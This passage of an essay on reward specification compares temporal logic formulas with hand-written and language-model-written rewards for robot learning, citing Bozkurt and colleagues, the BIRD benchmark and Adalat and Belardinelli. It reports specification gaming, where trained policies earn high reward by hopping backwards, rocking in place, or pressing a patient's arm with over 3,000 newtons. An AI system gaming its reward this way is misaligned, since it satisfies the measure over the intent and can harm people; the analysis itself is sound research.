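Bozkurt and colleagues make a stronger claim for plain LTL, that writing the desired properties in it "inherently prevents mismatches" between intended and learned behaviour. Their own robot experiments give a reason for doubt. The task for their simulated legged robots was to keep the torso above a critical height, accelerate, and then come to a full stop. The formula for the last two parts is

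F(speed > v₁ ∧ F speed < v₀),

where the speed is positive when the robot moves forward. They set v₀ to 0, so the second condition holds only when the robot is moving backwards. A robot that comes to a perfect stop doesn't meet it. A robot that stumbles backwards for an instant does, and may then start running again. Their agents may well have learned to stop, but the formula doesn't require it. LTL prevents a mismatch between the formula and the behaviour that satisfies it, which is useful, but a mismatch between the formula and the intention can remain.

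The formula also contains numbers. Bozkurt and colleagues chose a v₁ that was challenging but achievable for each robot (1 metre per second for the one-legged Hopper and 3 for the two-legged Cheetah). They chose the critical heights to suit each robot's build. These thresholds are easier to discuss than a discount factor because they have units and an engineer can measure them, but they still determine which behaviour counts as success.

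Plain LTL has no numbers, so it cannot rank the behaviours that satisfy a formula. In another example by Bozkurt and colleagues, a car travelling at 10 metres per second must stop in a parking area and never touch the grass beyond it. Any constant deceleration between 2.5 and 5 metres per second squared satisfies the formula. The passengers would probably prefer gentler braking, and a cautious engineer might want the car to stop well before the grass, but plain LTL treats all these stops as equally good. This limitation originally motivated graded logics.

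Grades can also return during training. To give the learner a smoother signal, Bozkurt and colleagues replace each true-or-false fact with a probability. If a measurement exceeds its limit by g, the fact is true with probability 1/(1 + e^(−g)). This probability depends on the unit of measurement. A margin of 10 centimetres gives 0.525 if the engineer records it in metres (g = 0.1) and 0.99995 in centimetres (g = 10).

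A proven bound limits how far the smoothed return can be from the strict one. For a formula with one fact, a tolerance of 10 centimetres and β = 0.997, the bound is 0.994 if distances are in metres, which barely constrains a return between 0 and 1, and 0.015 if they are in centimetres. Changing the unit of measurement therefore changes how closely the training signal follows the formula.

The smoothing was very useful, though. In a task with a pole on a moving cart, algorithms that used the smoothed signal's gradients had nearly satisfied the formula after 20 million steps. PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms that don't use those gradients, did much worse, and SAC earned almost no reward in any run even after 100 million steps. The successful algorithms also did much worse when Bozkurt and colleagues removed the smoothing. Plain LTL can therefore state the goal without grades, but it may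 still need something like them to make learning practical.

### Rewards written by language models

Graded logics now compete with automated reward design. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for methods in which a language model writes a reward function as a program. An algorithm trains agents with several candidate rewards, the method picks the best candidate, and the language model revises it. In the main experiments, most methods ran for five rounds of eight candidates, so a single search trained 40 policies.

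The researchers found diminishing returns from additional rounds. They think this is because most of the reward programs are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly tune the coefficients instead of changing the structure. These systems have therefore automated human engineers' trial and error, including the choice of numbers.

The tuning didn't bring the rewards closer to those the benchmark designers had written. On ten robot-arm tasks, the researchers measured the distance between each round's best reward and the designers' reward, using a measure that ignores potential shaping. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in ten. A smaller distance didn't predict a better benchmark score either, so quite different coefficients can train equally good policies, and many of the numbers seem close to conventions for the purpose of training.

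But a search can choose the reward's coefficients automatically only if it has a measure outside the reward, such as a fitness score, to evaluate the trained policy. BIRD separates the two: the agent learns from the reward, and the *fitness* measures how well the trained policy does the task. The search cannot check in the same way whether that measure expresses what people want.

The benchmark's human study shows that a policy can earn a high reward while behaving unnaturally. Two of the researchers rated video clips of trained policies for task completion and for naturalness, meaning whether the robot did the task in the way they expected. For walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward supplied with the environment, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand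 that earned a comparable reward by hopping while facing backwards or rocking in place.

Both raters were authors who knew the purpose of the study, although they didn't see which method had produced each clip. They agreed less on naturalness (rank correlation 0.54) than on completion (0.83). But 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for the humanoid were the lowest possible score, so it seems unlikely that outside raters would have found these policies natural. A larger study could show how much people disagree about less extreme cases.

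*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* didn't test any logical specifications, so its results don't show whether a formula would have done better or worse. The reference reward for walking multiplies scores for posture, forward speed and low effort. If each score lies between 0 and 1, the product can't exceed the smallest of them. Replacing the product with a graded "and", which takes the minimum, would therefore give the robot that hopped backwards at least as high a score. The specification doesn't require the robot to face forwards, and somebody has to think of adding that requirement in either notation.

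A formula such as "eventually reach a point ten metres ahead" would give no credit for rocking in place. A hand-written reward could also measure progress, but temporal logic encourages specifiers to think about events that should happen, which may make them less likely to reward rocking by mistake.

In another task, a robot arm had to scratch a patient's itch. One learned policy scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A plain "always" with a limit on the force would be an excellent specification for this task, since no amount of scratching can make up for exceeding the limit. The specifier still needs a number, but can take one that others have already studied from published safety standards for robots that work near people.

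The raters' judgements of completion also agreed best with scores based on a simple event. On the robot-arm tasks, the score records whether the environment's success flag came on during the run, which is a plain "eventually". Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.78. On the humanoid tasks, where the study used the shaped reference reward as the score, the correlation was 0.26. This is only weak evidence that event-based scores are easier to get right, because robot-arm tasks are also easier to judge on video, and there were only two humanoid tasks, on which nearly all the policies looked bad.

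### Graded logic against hand-written rewards

Adalat and Belardinelli trained agents on the same tasks with quantitative monitors, yes-or-no monitors and the environments' own handcrafted rewards. The quantitative monitors did at least as well as the yes-or-no ones in every environment, and better where graded information was available. The quantitative monitors beat the handcrafted rewards in some cases but not all.

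This is good evidence that a graded formula can produce a competitive training signal. It is weaker evidence that graded logic makes rewards easier to design, because someone still has to choose the grades. The monitors combine facts only through "not", "and", "or" and the temporal operators, so when the facts are true-or-false, the quantitative monitor gives no more feedback than a true-or-false one. The extra feedback comes from graded facts, such as how true "at the depot" is when the robot is 10 metres away. The function 1 − distance/50 gives 0.8, while 1/(1 + distance) gives about 0.09. Choosing between them is the same kind of decision an engineer makes when writing a shaped reward by hand.

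Adalat and Belardinelli measured how quickly training converged and how fully the agents completed their tasks. They didn't measure how long it took to write each formula or handcrafted reward, how many attempts it took, or how often the first attempt led to unwanted behaviour. The sceptic's argument is about these three things, and no published comparison appears to have measured them for graded logic.
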